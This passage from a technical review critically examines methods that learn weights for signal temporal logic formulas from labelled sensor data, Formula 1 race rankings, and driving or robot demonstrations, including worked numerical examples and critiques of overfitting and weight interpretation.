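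Other studies have found similar problems. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic, and many misunderstood basic operators such as "until". Siu and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that people again had more trouble recognising that a recording breaks a formula than that it satisfies one. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance through active learning, here a way of teaching people, but the task remained hard. Halder and colleagues acknowledge the doubts about readability but reply that in practice experts write the formulas or derive them from data. This answers the worry about passengers but helps less with experts who can't tell when they have misread a formula.

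None of these studies included weights, which can only give a reader more to work out. Karagulle and colleagues (2024) call the magnitude of weights "not easy to interpret" because a heavier clause doesn't always have more influence. They regard only the resulting order of the drives as interpretable. Learned weights also aren't unique. In the example with two answers, a learner could return a ratio of 2.1 or 2.9, and the difference would reflect nothing about the passenger.

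Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example behaviours next to a specification, and letting them choose between several specifications instead of approving one. With pairwise questions, participants judge only the drives and never see the formula. There is therefore a stronger case for learning weights from people's choices than for asking people to read the weights. A passenger can check the result by watching the top-ranked drive, as in the simulator study.

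*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the same idea to the formula itself, in a version of linear temporal logic for finite recordings. The user labels behaviours as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in plain language. Each label rules out every candidate formula that contradicts it, and the method can start from millions of candidates. Weight learning doesn't choose among formulas, so if an engineer's formula omits something the passenger cares about, more answers can't add it. The learner will instead adjust the weights on the existing clauses to approximate it as closely as those clauses allow.

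## Learning weights from labelled data and race results

Labels such as "occupied" or "vacant" and the finishing order of a race record facts, whereas a passenger's choice between two drives expresses a preference. Weights that reproduce these facts describe the data rather than what anyone wants, but they can be tested clearly for overfitting on cases held back from training.

### A network built from a formula

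Yan and Julius start from a template, a formula with a fixed structure and unspecified numbers, and turn each part into a unit of a neural network. For "always[0,15] π", sixteen units compute the margin of the predicate π, one per time step. Another unit combines these margins into a score using the averaging rule. In a nested formula, the scores of the inner operators are inputs to the outer ones.

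Each training signal has a label l of 1 or −1, and its score r should have the same sign as the label. Training minimizes the sum of e^(−ζlr) over all signals, where ζ is a positive constant. With ζ = 1, a signal labelled 1 adds 0.14 to the sum if it scores 2, and 7.4 if it scores −2. Because the averaging rule is smooth, backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, can adjust the weights and the numbers in the predicate together.

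Yan and Julius tested the method on sensor readings of temperature, relative humidity, light, carbon dioxide and humidity ratio, taken every minute in an office in February 2015. They cut the recordings into 16-minute segments in which the room was either occupied or empty throughout, and used 744 segments for training and 186 for testing.

| Method | Test accuracy | Errors in 186 |
|---|---|---|
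| Linear discriminant analysis, nearest neighbours, logistic regression, support vector machine | 100% | 0 |
| Weighted formula, naive Bayes, random forest | 99.46% | 1 |
| Decision tree | 98.38% | 3 |

Four simpler methods made no errors, so accuracy doesn't justify choosing the weighted formula. Yan and Julius argue for it on readability and speed. Training it took 0.385 seconds, compared with 269.7 seconds for an ordinary STL formula learned by an older optimisation method. Yan and Julius give the ordinary formula but not its accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights helped.

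The learned predicate is effectively that light is above about 131. The coefficient on light is 0.0075, and the other four readings contribute almost nothing in ordinary units. The time weights range from 0.013 at minute 12 to 0.117 at minute 10, although occupancy never changes within a segment and neither minute has a special role. This ninefold difference is probably due to chance in the training.

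### What pruning deletes

Yan and Julius set small weights to zero by keeping only those above a threshold, or only a chosen number of the largest. Alternatively, they give each weight a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the probability of keeping it. The network learns the gates along with the weights, and two penalty terms push most gates towards 0 and the rest towards 1.

| Time weights kept, out of 16 | Test accuracy |
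|---|---|
| 2 or 4 largest | 98.38% |
| 6 largest | 98.92% |
| 8 to 14 largest | 99.46% |
| 4, chosen by gates | 98.92% |

Deleting 14 of the 16 time steps caused only two more errors, as one would expect if the light usually stays on or off for a whole segment.

However, wSTL requires positive weights, and a weight of zero removes its time step from the formula. In another of Yan and Julius's examples, a robot delivers a package, and the learned formula "always[0,4] π" has nearly all its weight on steps 3 and 4, so they suggest checking only those two steps. A robot that breaks π only at steps 0, 1 and 2 would pass this check, although it violates the template.

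Their own calculation of how much to prune has the same effect. They point out that a signal's positive score stays positive when the weights on all its failing steps drop to zero. Setting those weights to zero does no harm when the goal is to reproduce a label, but if the formula is a safety rule, it removes from the score exactly the moments at which the signal broke the rule.

Even before pruning, the network's classification can differ from whether the segment satisfies the formula, because the averaging rule isn't sound. With the learned office weights, a segment with a margin of −0.1 at minute 12 and 0.5 at every other minute violates "always[0,15] π" but scores +0.49, so the network classifies the room as occupied. The 99.46% is therefore the accuracy of classifying by the network's score, and classifying by whether the segment satisfies the formula could be more or less accurate.

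### Rain, mice and a return to unweighted formulas

Baharisangari, Hirota and colleagues (2021), in *Weighted Graph-Based Signal Temporal Logic Inference Using Neural Networks*, added weights on neighbouring places to formulas such as "at least one neighbouring region satisfies π". Their method predicted the next day's rain in 49 Australian regions with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for a decision tree, 81.0% for nearest neighbours, 82.6% for a support vector machine and 84.7% for an ordinary neural network. In detecting a lockdown from simulated COVID-19 data, the weighted formula and three comparison methods all scored 100%.

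For the town of Albury, they conclude from the weights that Mount Ginini and Melbourne Airport are the best indicators of rain. But the weight for Canberra is 0.144, while the weight for Tuggeranong, a district of Canberra, is 0.032. Two places in one city have much the same weather, so a network can divide the weight between them in many ways without losing accuracy. Either weight is therefore a poor measure of how useful that place is for predicting rain.

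In their 2022 follow-up, Yan and colleagues put weighted formulas at the branches of a decision tree. On protein measurements from 67 mice, the tree identified the stage of wound healing with an average accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 77.0% for the best of three neural networks. On 85 standard time-series datasets, it averaged 84.7%, while the best existing method averaged 86.1%. For these datasets, they picked the model that did best on the test data, so 84.7% is probably too high.

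Yan and colleagues also show how they intend readers to use the weights. To tell fly outlines from beetle outlines, the network learned a formula in which one clause had a weight of 0.0029 and the other 0.9971. Dropping the lighter clause left the accuracy unchanged. In the remaining clause, "always" covers steps 0 to 531, but five steps hold 96% of the weight, so Yan and colleagues read the requirement as applying from step 477 to step 481. That reading may describe the data well, but it is a different formula, because it ignores 527 of the 532 steps that the original covers.

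Li and colleagues argued in 2022 that weighted formulas are hard to interpret unless someone removes the complicated weights by hand. Their network uses weights of 0 or 1 that only select clauses and time steps, so it produces an ordinary STL formula. On pairs of simulated driving behaviours, the gap between the best and worst error rates was about 10 percentage points for their network and 50 for one that used the usual softmax averaging. On recordings of ships near a harbour, their network made no errors after 12 seconds of training and returned a formula with two clauses.

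Most of the recent classification work follows this route. In 2024, Li and colleagues extended the method to create TLINet, which also learns which operators to use. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) combined TLINet with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to produce a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) and *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) use the same combination, and *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) extends it to problems with many classes. The weights in these papers no longer express degrees of importance.

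*Guided by Stars* (2025) keeps graded weights but applies them outside the logic. Its system, STELLE, computes a signal's plain robustness for each formula in a fixed set, then learns how relevant each formula is to classifying that signal. A relevance weight near zero means that the classifier makes little use of the formula, but it doesn't change the formula's meaning.

Fronda and Abbas (2022) found in *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas* that different formulas, even without weights, can reach similar error rates on the same data. When that happens, the labels alone can't determine which formula describes the system. Adding a weight to every clause and time step leaves even more candidates.

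### From products to sums

Learning from rankings keeps the engineer's formula and the multiplying rule, but it is computationally difficult. A MILP can encode the weighted score when the weights are known, but when they are unknown the score contains products of unknowns, which a linear program can't handle. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle and colleagues remove these products by structural pruning and then taking a logarithm.

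They illustrate the first step with the formula "eventually[3,5] (0 ≤ s ≤ 5)" and the signal 5, 6, 7, −1, 4, 2. The condition 0 ≤ s ≤ 5 joins two predicates, s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 5, with "and".

| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal s | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Margin of s ≥ 0 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Margin of s ≤ 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| "And" | −1 | 1 | 2 |

"Eventually" takes the largest value in the last row, which is 2, so the signal satisfies the formula. The value at step 3 stays negative under any positive weight, so it can never be the largest. Structural pruning removes that step and both of its predicates from the calculation for this signal.

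Unlike the pruning in Yan and Julius's network, this doesn't change the formula's meaning. It removes only what can't affect one signal's score, so for another signal it may keep step 3 and remove something else.

Let a and b be the weights on "s ≥ 0" and "s ≤ 5", and let u₄ and u₅ be the weights on the two remaining steps. The weighted score is

max(u₄ · min(4a, b), u₅ · min(2a, 3b)).

The solver has to choose all four weights, so terms such as u₄ · a are products of unknowns. But every number left in the expression is positive, so it has a logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. With capital letters for the logarithms of the weights, the logarithm of the score is

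max(U₄ + min(A + ln 4, B), U₅ + min(A + ln 2, B + ln 3)).

The unknowns A, B, U₄ and U₅ now appear only in sums, and the solver can compute ln 2, ln 3 and ln 4 in advance. Binary variables can indicate which term sets each minimum and maximum, as in the control problems, so the problem becomes a MILP.

The method must prune before it takes logarithms because a negative margin has no logarithm. For a signal that violates the formula, pruning leaves only negative margins, so the method takes the logarithms of their absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum.

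Suppose a second signal equals 3 at steps 3, 4 and 5. Its margins are 3 and 2 at every step, so its plain score is 2, the same as the first signal's. If a user prefers the first signal, the solver could set a to 2 and every other weight to 1. The first signal then scores max(min(8, 1), min(4, 3)) = 3 and the second scores min(6, 2) = 2. The logarithms of these scores, 1.10 and 0.69, are in the same order because a larger number has a larger logarithm.

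Another binary variable for each pair records whether the weights order that pair correctly, and the solver maximises the number of correctly ordered pairs. A ranking of P signals gives P(P − 1)/2 pairs. If the solver runs to completion, it proves that no other weights order more pairs correctly. Karagulle and colleagues reuse both steps in their 2026 test for rank-realizability.

Karagulle and colleagues prove that the logarithm doesn't change which weights are best. This holds when the objective is the number of correct pairs, because that number depends only on order. But their Formula 1 experiment also penalises the size of the weights, which is not a linear function of their logarithms, and they don't explain how the linear program handles this term. If it penalises the logarithms instead, it favours weights near 1 rather than small weights.

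### One changed answer

The robot test uses the familiar task of visiting A or B, then C, while avoiding an unsafe square. Karagulle and colleagues drew ten random sets of weights, generated a trajectory from each and grouped the trajectories into five pairs. They then learned weights from three sets of preferences between the paired trajectories: an original set, the same set with one answer flipped, and the same set with all five flipped. A controller planned a new trajectory from each set of learned weights.

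The three planned trajectories differ, and Karagulle and colleagues conclude that the method responds even to small changes in preference. They don't report how many of the five answers each set of weights matches or whose preferences the original set records.

Five separate pairs allow only 32 possible sets of answers, and a formula with dozens of weights may be able to match most of them. Many sets of weights will usually fit the same five answers, and each can lead to a different route. The flipped answer might therefore have changed the route, or the solver might have returned another of the many solutions. Solving the original problem several times from different starting points would show how much the route varies when the preferences stay the same.

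### Ranking Formula 1 drivers

In the larger experiment, Karagulle and colleagues learned weights from results of the Italian Grand Prix at Monza. They trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested on the 2025 race. They left out 2023 because a false start shortened the race from 53 laps to 51. The weighted formula has to give higher scores to cars that finish in better positions.

| Clause | What it requires |
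|---|---|
| Progress | The share of the race the car completes is at least 0 |
| Grid | The starting position is at most 20 |
| Gap | Outside safety-car periods, the lap-time difference to the car in front is at most 30 seconds |
| Lap time | Outside safety-car periods, the corrected lap time is at most 150 seconds |
| Pit stops | Any pit stop takes at most 30 seconds |

The corrected lap time excludes time in the pits and subtracts 0.033 seconds for each kilogram of fuel on board, or about 3.3 seconds for a full 100-kilogram tank.

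These clauses hardly act as requirements, because a share can't be negative and no car in a field of 20 starts below 20th. They are there to supply margins for the weights to multiply, like the loose comfort limits in the passenger study. The choice of threshold still matters, because the grid clause as printed gives the car that starts 20th a margin of zero, and no weights can then lift its score above zero, however well it races.

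The formula also can't count pit stops, although Karagulle and colleagues list few stops as part of a good race. "Always" takes the smallest weighted margin, so a second stop affects the clause only if its weighted margin is smaller than the first's.

The formula can have 225 weights if every operator has its own. There are 5 on the clauses, 53 on the laps in each of four clauses, 2 on the grid clause's time steps and 2 for each of the three "if … then" conditions, which are logically "or" formulas. The training data are the finishing orders of three races with 20 cars each, which give 570 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, because the 19 pairs of neighbours in a finishing order determine all its other pairs, so 57 comparisons determine the whole training set.

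Karagulle and colleagues ran the experiment once with only the cars that finished and once with all cars, including those that retired or never started. They repeated both versions without the lap-time clause. In each case, the solver began from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and stopped after four hours. For comparison, they repeated the random sampling 1,000 times, with 10,000 sets each, and reported the mean and standard deviation. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in the right order, so a random ranking would average 50%.

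| Formula and method | Finishers, training | Finishers, test | All cars, training | All cars, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five clauses, sampling | 86.7 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 2.6 | 81.2 ± 0.8 | 78.8 ± 10.4 |
| Five clauses, MILP | 92.9 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| No lap-time clause, sampling | 86.7 ± 0.7 | 82.5 ± 2.5 | 81.3 ± 0.8 | 78.9 ± 10.0 |
| No lap-time clause, MILP | 93.9 | 81.7 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

### Better fits, but not better predictions

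Among the finishers, the MILP improved training accuracy by about six points over sampling but did not improve accuracy on the test race. The test percentages correspond to 18 finishers in 2025, or 153 pairs. The MILP's 81.7% is 125 correct pairs, about one fewer than the sampling average. The extra training accuracy came from details of the earlier races that didn't recur.

With all cars and all five clauses, the MILP scored 85.3% on the test race, and Karagulle and colleagues say that the weights generalise to new seasons, cars and drivers. But this score comes from a single race and is within one standard deviation (10.4 points) of the sampling average of 78.8%.

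Over the 1,000 repetitions, training accuracy varied by less than one point, while test accuracy varied by about ten. Sets of weights that fit the three training races almost equally well gave very different predictions for the fourth. The two cars that failed to finish in 2025 probably account for much of the variation in test accuracy. They appear in 37 of the 190 pairs, so their place in the ranking can change the accuracy by up to 19 points.

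Overfitting is clearest when the formula omits the lap-time clause. With all cars included, the MILP ordered 90.2% of the training pairs correctly but only 64.7% of the test pairs, below the sampling average of 78.9%. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge the overfitting and suggest a stronger penalty on the weights or a more representative formula.

The number of weights doesn't explain the difference, because dropping the clause reduces it from 225 to 169. The training results are also odd, because the five-clause formula reached 85.3% and the four-clause one 90.2%, although the five-clause formula should be able to fit the data at least as well. If every car meets the lap-time limit, a very large weight on the lap-time clause keeps that clause from ever setting the minimum, so the two formulas give the same scores.

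Either the solver ran out of time before it found the best weights for the longer formula, or the penalty on the weights kept it from choosing them. Either way, the five-clause formula may have predicted the 2025 race better partly because the solver had fitted it less closely to the earlier races. More computing time could then raise its training accuracy and lower its test accuracy. Karagulle and colleagues note that the solution may not be optimal because of the time limit, but they don't consider this explanation for the better test result.

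### What the weights say about racing

Karagulle and colleagues also rank the clauses by importance, based on the learned weights, and suggest that teams could use the ranking to improve their race strategy.

| Rank | Finishers only | All cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting position | Lap times |
| 2 | Lap times | Completed laps |
| 3 | Pit times | Starting position |
| 4 | Gap to the car in front | Pit times |
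| 5 | Completed laps | Gap to the car in front |

Some of the change makes sense because finishers complete nearly the same number of laps. That clause can do little to separate them, but it easily separates a finisher from a car that retires on lap 10. A clause's importance here is therefore how useful it is for sorting a particular group of cars. It doesn't show what a driver should work on, and a team seeking advice would get a different answer depending on whether the analyst included the retirements.

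It is also unclear how the clauses were ranked. Under the multiplying rule, a larger weight on a satisfied clause of an "and" gives that clause less influence, so ranking the clauses by weight would put them in roughly the wrong order. Many sets of weights also fit the training races about equally well, so another run of the solver might produce a third ranking even with the same cars.

Karagulle and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, not a study of Formula 1. Its only baseline is random sampling, which also learns weights. They don't report the accuracy of the same formula with every weight equal to 1, which would show what the weights contribute and would take one calculation per car.

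Ranking the cars by starting order, which is known before the race, and by total race time would also help put 81.7% in context. Total race time can nearly be calculated from the formula's inputs, which include every lap time and pit stop. For cars that complete the full distance, adding up the times gives the finishing order almost exactly, apart from penalties. The formula has data from the whole race but still misorders 28 of 153 pairs, so it is losing information, probably because a minimum keeps one lap and discards the rest.

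Karagulle and colleagues also tried to predict the final order during the race. Among the finishers, accuracy passed 85% after fifteen laps. This task is more useful because the final order can't yet be worked out by adding up lap times. Puzzlingly, the accuracy is higher than the 81.7% in the table for the full race. Later laps may have made the ranking worse, or the two figures may come from different calculations.

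With four usable races, a fairer test would be to leave out each year in turn, learn the weights from the other three, and compare the weighted and unweighted formulas on the year left out. The results could also be used to choose between the four-clause and five-clause formulas without relying on 2025 alone. Anyone who picks the five-clause formula because it did better in 2025 has used the test race to choose it, and needs another race to check that choice.

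## Learning weights from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task, such as driving a car up to a pedestrian crossing. It holds far more detail than an answer to "which of these two drives do you prefer?". It shows how hard the driver braked, where in the lane the car was and when it set off again, including things nobody thought to ask about. But while a comparison identifies a drive that the person liked less, a demonstration doesn't show what the driver rejected. A car may pass 5 metres from a pedestrian because the driver wanted the space, because the road happened to be wide, or by chance.

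Weights that reproduce someone's own driving could also be a poor guide to the ride that person wants as a passenger. In their 2023 paper, Karagulle and colleagues cite evidence that drivers tend to want an autonomous vehicle to drive differently from the way they do.

### An objective that returns the plain score

In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues extended weight learning from comparisons and rankings to demonstrations. The engineer supplies a formula φ and a set of "desired" trajectories σ₁, …, σ_D, and the learner looks for the weights w that maximise

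r(σ₁, φ_w) + … + r(σ_D, φ_w),

where r is the weighted score under the multiplying rule and every weight is positive. They ran no experiment with demonstrations. Their robot test uses pairs of trajectories, and their Formula 1 study uses finishing orders.

If every demonstration satisfies the formula, this sum has no maximum, because doubling the outermost weights doubles every score. The learner therefore needs an upper limit on the weights, such as the limit of 1 from the 2023 paper. But with a limit, the objective has a solution that hardly depends on the data. Parts of the formula with negative scores can't affect the result, and raising the weight on a positive score raises their product. A minimum or maximum never falls when one of its inputs rises, so raising a weight never lowers a demonstration's score. Setting every weight to the upper limit is therefore always optimal, and if that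 limit is 1, the result is ordinary robustness.

Choosing the weights that maximize a demonstration's score can rank another drive above the demonstrated one, as the two drives from the passenger example show. Drive A has a distance margin of 3 and a speed margin of 1, and drive B has a margin of 2 on both. Let a be the weight on distance and b the weight on speed, each at most 1. If a driver demonstrates A, the learner maximizes min(3a, b), which reaches its largest value of 1 when b = 1 and a is anywhere from 1/3 to 1. With both weights at 1, B scores 2 and A scores 1, so B ranks above the demonstrated drive. With a = 0.4 and b = 1, A scores 1 and B scores 0.8. Both solutions are optimal, so the solver may return either ranking. If a second driver demonstrates B, the only solution is a = b = 1, which is also optimal for the first driver even though the two drove differently.

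When the learner works from comparisons, a limit of 1 is harmless because only the ratios of the weights affect the order. Here, however, the limit determines the learned weights. A limit other than 1 also makes them depend on how the engineer nested the formula. In the robot task with regions A, B and C, if every operator has its own weights, the inequalities for region C are nested under four weighted operators and those for the outer boundary under three. With a limit of 10, their base weights become 10,000 and 1,000, a tenfold difference unrelated to the demonstrations.

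Demonstrations that violate the formula favour lower weights, since raising a weight never improves a negative score. Suppose the speed clause, with weight b, sets the score of three drives, and its margins are 1, 1 and −3. The total score is −b, so the learner lowers b towards zero. If the third margin were −1, the total would be b, and the learner would raise b to its upper limit.

### Changing the objective

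A penalty on large weights would make the best weights depend on the drive. Suppose the learner subtracts 0.2 times the sum of the weights from the score. For drive A, the best weights are a = 1/3 and b = 1, because lowering a to 1/3 reduces the penalty without reducing the score.

Fixing the sum of the weights has a similar effect, because one weight can then rise only if another falls. The table compares the options for weights of at most 1.

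| Objective | Best (a, b) if the driver demonstrates A | Drive that then scores higher | Best (a, b) if the driver demonstrates B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the demonstration | a from 1/3 to 1, b = 1 | Either | (1, 1) |
| Score minus 0.2(a + b) | (1/3, 1) | A | (1, 1) |
| Score, with a + b = 1 | (1/4, 3/4) | A | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Score minus the other drive's score | (1/3, 1) | A | (1, 1) |

If the weights must sum to a fixed total, the best weight for each clause of an "and", given a single demonstration, is inversely proportional to that clause's margin. These are the Tchebycheff weights described earlier, which rank a chosen trajectory first. The learned weights now depend on the demonstration, but they would rank even a clumsy drive first if no available drive beats it on every clause.

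The normalised rule converts weights to shares, so their total is fixed. Maximising its score for drive A gives distance a share of 3/4 and speed a share of 1/4. The order of the weights is reversed, but the meaning is the same, because a heavier clause has more influence under this rule.

Contrasting examples help only if they are informative. In the last row of the table, the rejected drive is B. If the rejected drive had margins of 4 and 0.5 instead, every a from 1/3 to 1 would again be equally good. The choice of contrasts therefore matters as much as the demonstration, and someone has to supply them or make assumptions about what the driver could have done.

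### Learning the formula instead

Most methods that learn from demonstrations learn the requirement itself. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* describes methods that learn formulas from good behaviours, and sometimes from bad ones too, or that fill in predicate thresholds. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* presents a method that needs only positive examples, and notes that most others also need negative ones. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) continues this line of work.

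Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) combine formula learning with a controller in *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control*. In generative adversarial methods, one component produces imitations while another learns to tell them from the originals, so the imitations can serve as the rejected alternatives that the demonstrations lack. An engineer can edit the learned formula by hand to adapt the robot to situations outside the demonstrations.

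*Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) starts from a policy that a robot has already learned. It generates a weighted formula to describe that policy, filtering out predicates to keep the description short. The formula can explain what the robot does, but it is not evidence that anyone wanted that behavior.

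### Performance graphs

Researchers at the University of Southern California have developed methods that learn priorities from demonstrations, though not as wSTL weights. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses STL to score and rank imperfect demonstrations, then turns the ranking into rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error. The user had to state which requirements mattered more. The PeGLearn algorithm, introduced in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022), learns that order from the demonstrations.

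The requirements remain a list instead of forming one formula. PeGLearn proceeds as follows:

1. It computes each demonstration's plain robustness on each requirement and squeezes the results onto a common scale.
2. For each demonstration, it draws an arrow from a higher-scoring requirement to a lower-scoring one if the gap is at least a threshold ε. The arrow's strength is the gap.
3. It averages the arrows over all demonstrations. If two requirements have arrows in both directions, it keeps the difference, provided that this is at least ε.
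4. Each requirement's weight is the number of requirements minus the number from which arrows lead to it, directly or through others.

Take two drives and three requirements, with made-up scores.

| | Lane keeping | Speed limit | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Drive 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Weight, ε = 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight, ε = 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

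Apart from the effect of the threshold ε, the graph orders the requirements by average score. A softmax then turns the weights into shares by raising e to the power of each weight and dividing by the sum of the results. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the speed limit's share from 47% to 24%, so a threshold set by hand can matter as much as the demonstrations.

A demonstration's overall score is the weighted sum of its scores on the requirements. Puranic and colleagues prove that a demonstration that does at least as well as another on every requirement never ranks below it. This holds for any non-negative weights, including equal ones, so it doesn't support the learned weights in particular. The sum also isn't sound. With ε = 0.1, a drive that violates safe distance with a score of −0.9 but scores 0.9 on lane and speed totals 0.79, while a drive that satisfies all three with scores of 0.5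 totals 0.50. The reward step partly makes up for this by giving negative rewards to the states in demonstrations that violate the task.

### Testing the learned priorities

In a grid world with some random movement, robots trained with learned graphs succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 81% for those trained with human-defined graphs. Puranic and colleagues then simulated an industrial mobile robot, the MiR100, which had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles and respecting speed and time limits. They placed the robot, goal and obstacles at random in every episode. The 30 demonstrations came from another learning agent at different stages of its training, and half failed.

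| Learning algorithm | Success with PeGLearn rewards | Success with expert-designed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79% | 81% |
| D4PG | 90% | 93% |

With only 100 trials behind each figure, the differences could be due to chance. The robot clearly learned to do better than its demonstrations. But the comparison doesn't include a version with equal weights on all the requirements, so it doesn't show what the learned priorities contributed beyond the STL scores and the reward method.

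A study with 146 online participants tested the order itself. One of the researchers recorded 15 drives in the CARLA simulator, in three batches of five, with a different driving style for each batch. The requirements were staying near the lane centre, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe distance. Each participant watched one batch, rated the driver on each requirement and ranked the requirements according to the overall driving.

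PeGLearn's three-item orderings differed from the participants' in 47.5% of positions on average, compared with 66.0% for random orderings and 72.4% for a method that combined clustering with a support vector machine. The improvement over chance is statistically significant, but PeGLearn still got nearly half of the positions wrong.

Participants also judged what they saw on the screen. If their ranking and PeGLearn's both put lane keeping first, the match reflects how well the driver kept the lane and doesn't establish that the driver cared about it most. A more direct test would be to ask drivers to rank the requirements before driving, then compare their rankings with the graphs.

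Puranic and colleagues assume that performance reflects intention. Their follow-up, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023), instead penalizes the gaps between a trajectory's scores. It adds up the scores on all the requirements and subtracts λ times the sum of the gaps. Trajectories with scores of (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) both total 4, but their gaps add up to 6 and 2, so the second ranks higher. The 2022 method counted a gap as a priority, but the follow-up treats it as an imbalance for the robot to remove, so the ideal graph has no arrows.

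The new objective needs a careful choice of λ, which can range from 0 up to 1. A trajectory that scores (−1, 2, −1) on three requirements has a total of 0 and gaps that add up to 6, while one that scores −1 on all three has a total of −3 and no gaps. When λ is above 0.5, the objective ranks the second trajectory higher, even though it breaks all three requirements and the first breaks only two, by the same amounts.

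### Demonstrations as a reference path

Karagulle's group at the University of Michigan combined demonstrations with comparisons in 2024, in a controller called 4C. The demonstrations don't determine the weights there. A driver first records several drives and then, as a passenger, answers up to 20 questions about pairs of drives, from which the earlier question-by-question method learns the weights. The controller picks the driver's own demonstration with the highest weighted score and plans a trajectory that minimises

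J − λ · r,

where J is the distance between the planned and demonstrated trajectories and r is the weighted robustness, which has to be positive. J adds up the differences in position, speed and heading over time, with four multipliers that the researchers set by hand.

The demonstration supplies information about normal driving that the formula leaves out. In the test scene, a car approaches a crossing while a pedestrian walks across. The formula covers the distance to the pedestrian, the destination, acceleration and jerk, but not normal steering within a lane. When the researchers dropped J, the car in the resulting plans slowed down or steered towards the edge of the lane to get as far from the pedestrian as possible, which few drivers would do.

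They also tried three sets of weights: all ones, weights learned from a simulated person, and weights learned from the same person with every answer reversed. With λ = 0, all three necessarily gave the same path. With larger λ, the paths moved away from the demonstration and from one another. Under the reversed weights, the car drove through the crossing before the pedestrian arrived, although in the demonstration it stopped short of the crossing. In another test, the demonstration broke the rule by coming within 2 metres of the pedestrian. The planned trajectories kept the required distance under all three sets of weights, because the constraint r > 0 rules out a violation for any weights.

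Four people took part in a pilot study with a steering wheel and pedals. Three preferred the plan made with λ = 100 to one made with λ = 1, which they found unnatural. The λ = 1 plan probably left out the demonstration, since a small λ would otherwise have kept the plan closer to the driver's own path. Three of the four also preferred their own recorded drive to the λ = 100 plan because their own drive seemed smoother. The researchers suggest that the simplified vehicle model made the planned drive jerky, and they draw no broad conclusions from so few people. The study is evidence for adding a demonstration to the objective, but it doesn't test the learned weights, because no participant compared them with equal weights.

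### What a wide margin means

When demonstrations satisfy a requirement by a wide margin, PeGLearn gives that requirement a large weight in a sum. The multiplying rule with a fixed total gives it a small weight in a minimum, which also increases its influence. Both methods therefore treat a wide margin as a sign that the demonstrator cares about the requirement, but margins also depend on the demonstrator's skill and the scene.

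Suppose a driver aims for drive A, with margins of 3 and 1, but brakes late and comes 2 metres closer to the pedestrian. Both margins are then 1, and the learned weights change from 1/4 and 3/4 to 1/2 and 1/2. The braking error appears in the weights as a weaker concern for distance. If the nearest pedestrian is instead far away and the distance margin is 50, the weights become 1/51 and 50/51, and distance appears to be the driver's overwhelming priority in a scene where the driver didn't have to think about it.

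Puranic and colleagues' data on robotic surgery raise the same problem. An expert had rated eight surgeons on six criteria, including respect for tissue, flow of the operation and overall performance. PeGLearn produced different graphs for novices, intermediates and experts tying knots. Expert surgeons were rated higher for overall performance, relative to respect for tissue, than intermediates were. The researchers suggest that experts, who often operate several times in a row, concentrate on performance and flow, while trainees pay more attention to tissue. The ratings fit a simpler explanation equally well. Experience may improve some skills more than others, so a surgeon whose lowest rating is for respect for tissue doesn't necessarily consider it the least important criterion.

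More demonstrations reduce the effect of occasional mistakes, but not of a habit or physical limit that affects every recording. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Puranic and colleagues criticise several of its methods for treating imperfect demonstrations as noisy deviations from the best behaviour, and therefore needing many demonstrations. The assumption of noise doesn't hold for a driver who always brakes late. Even perfect demonstrations couldn't identify every weight under the multiplying rule, because of the shared base weights that Karagulle and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper.

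The learner can infer more from demonstrations in different scenes. Suppose a driver chose A when B was also possible. As with the passenger, the speed weight must then be more than twice the distance weight. On a wider road with a higher speed limit, the same driver can choose between margins of (6, 2) and (3, 3). Any weights that explain the first choice predict (6, 2). But a driver who wants 3 metres of spare distance and no more would choose (3, 3). No fixed pair of weights can explain both choices, and the learner could not discover this from repeated demonstrations of the first drive.
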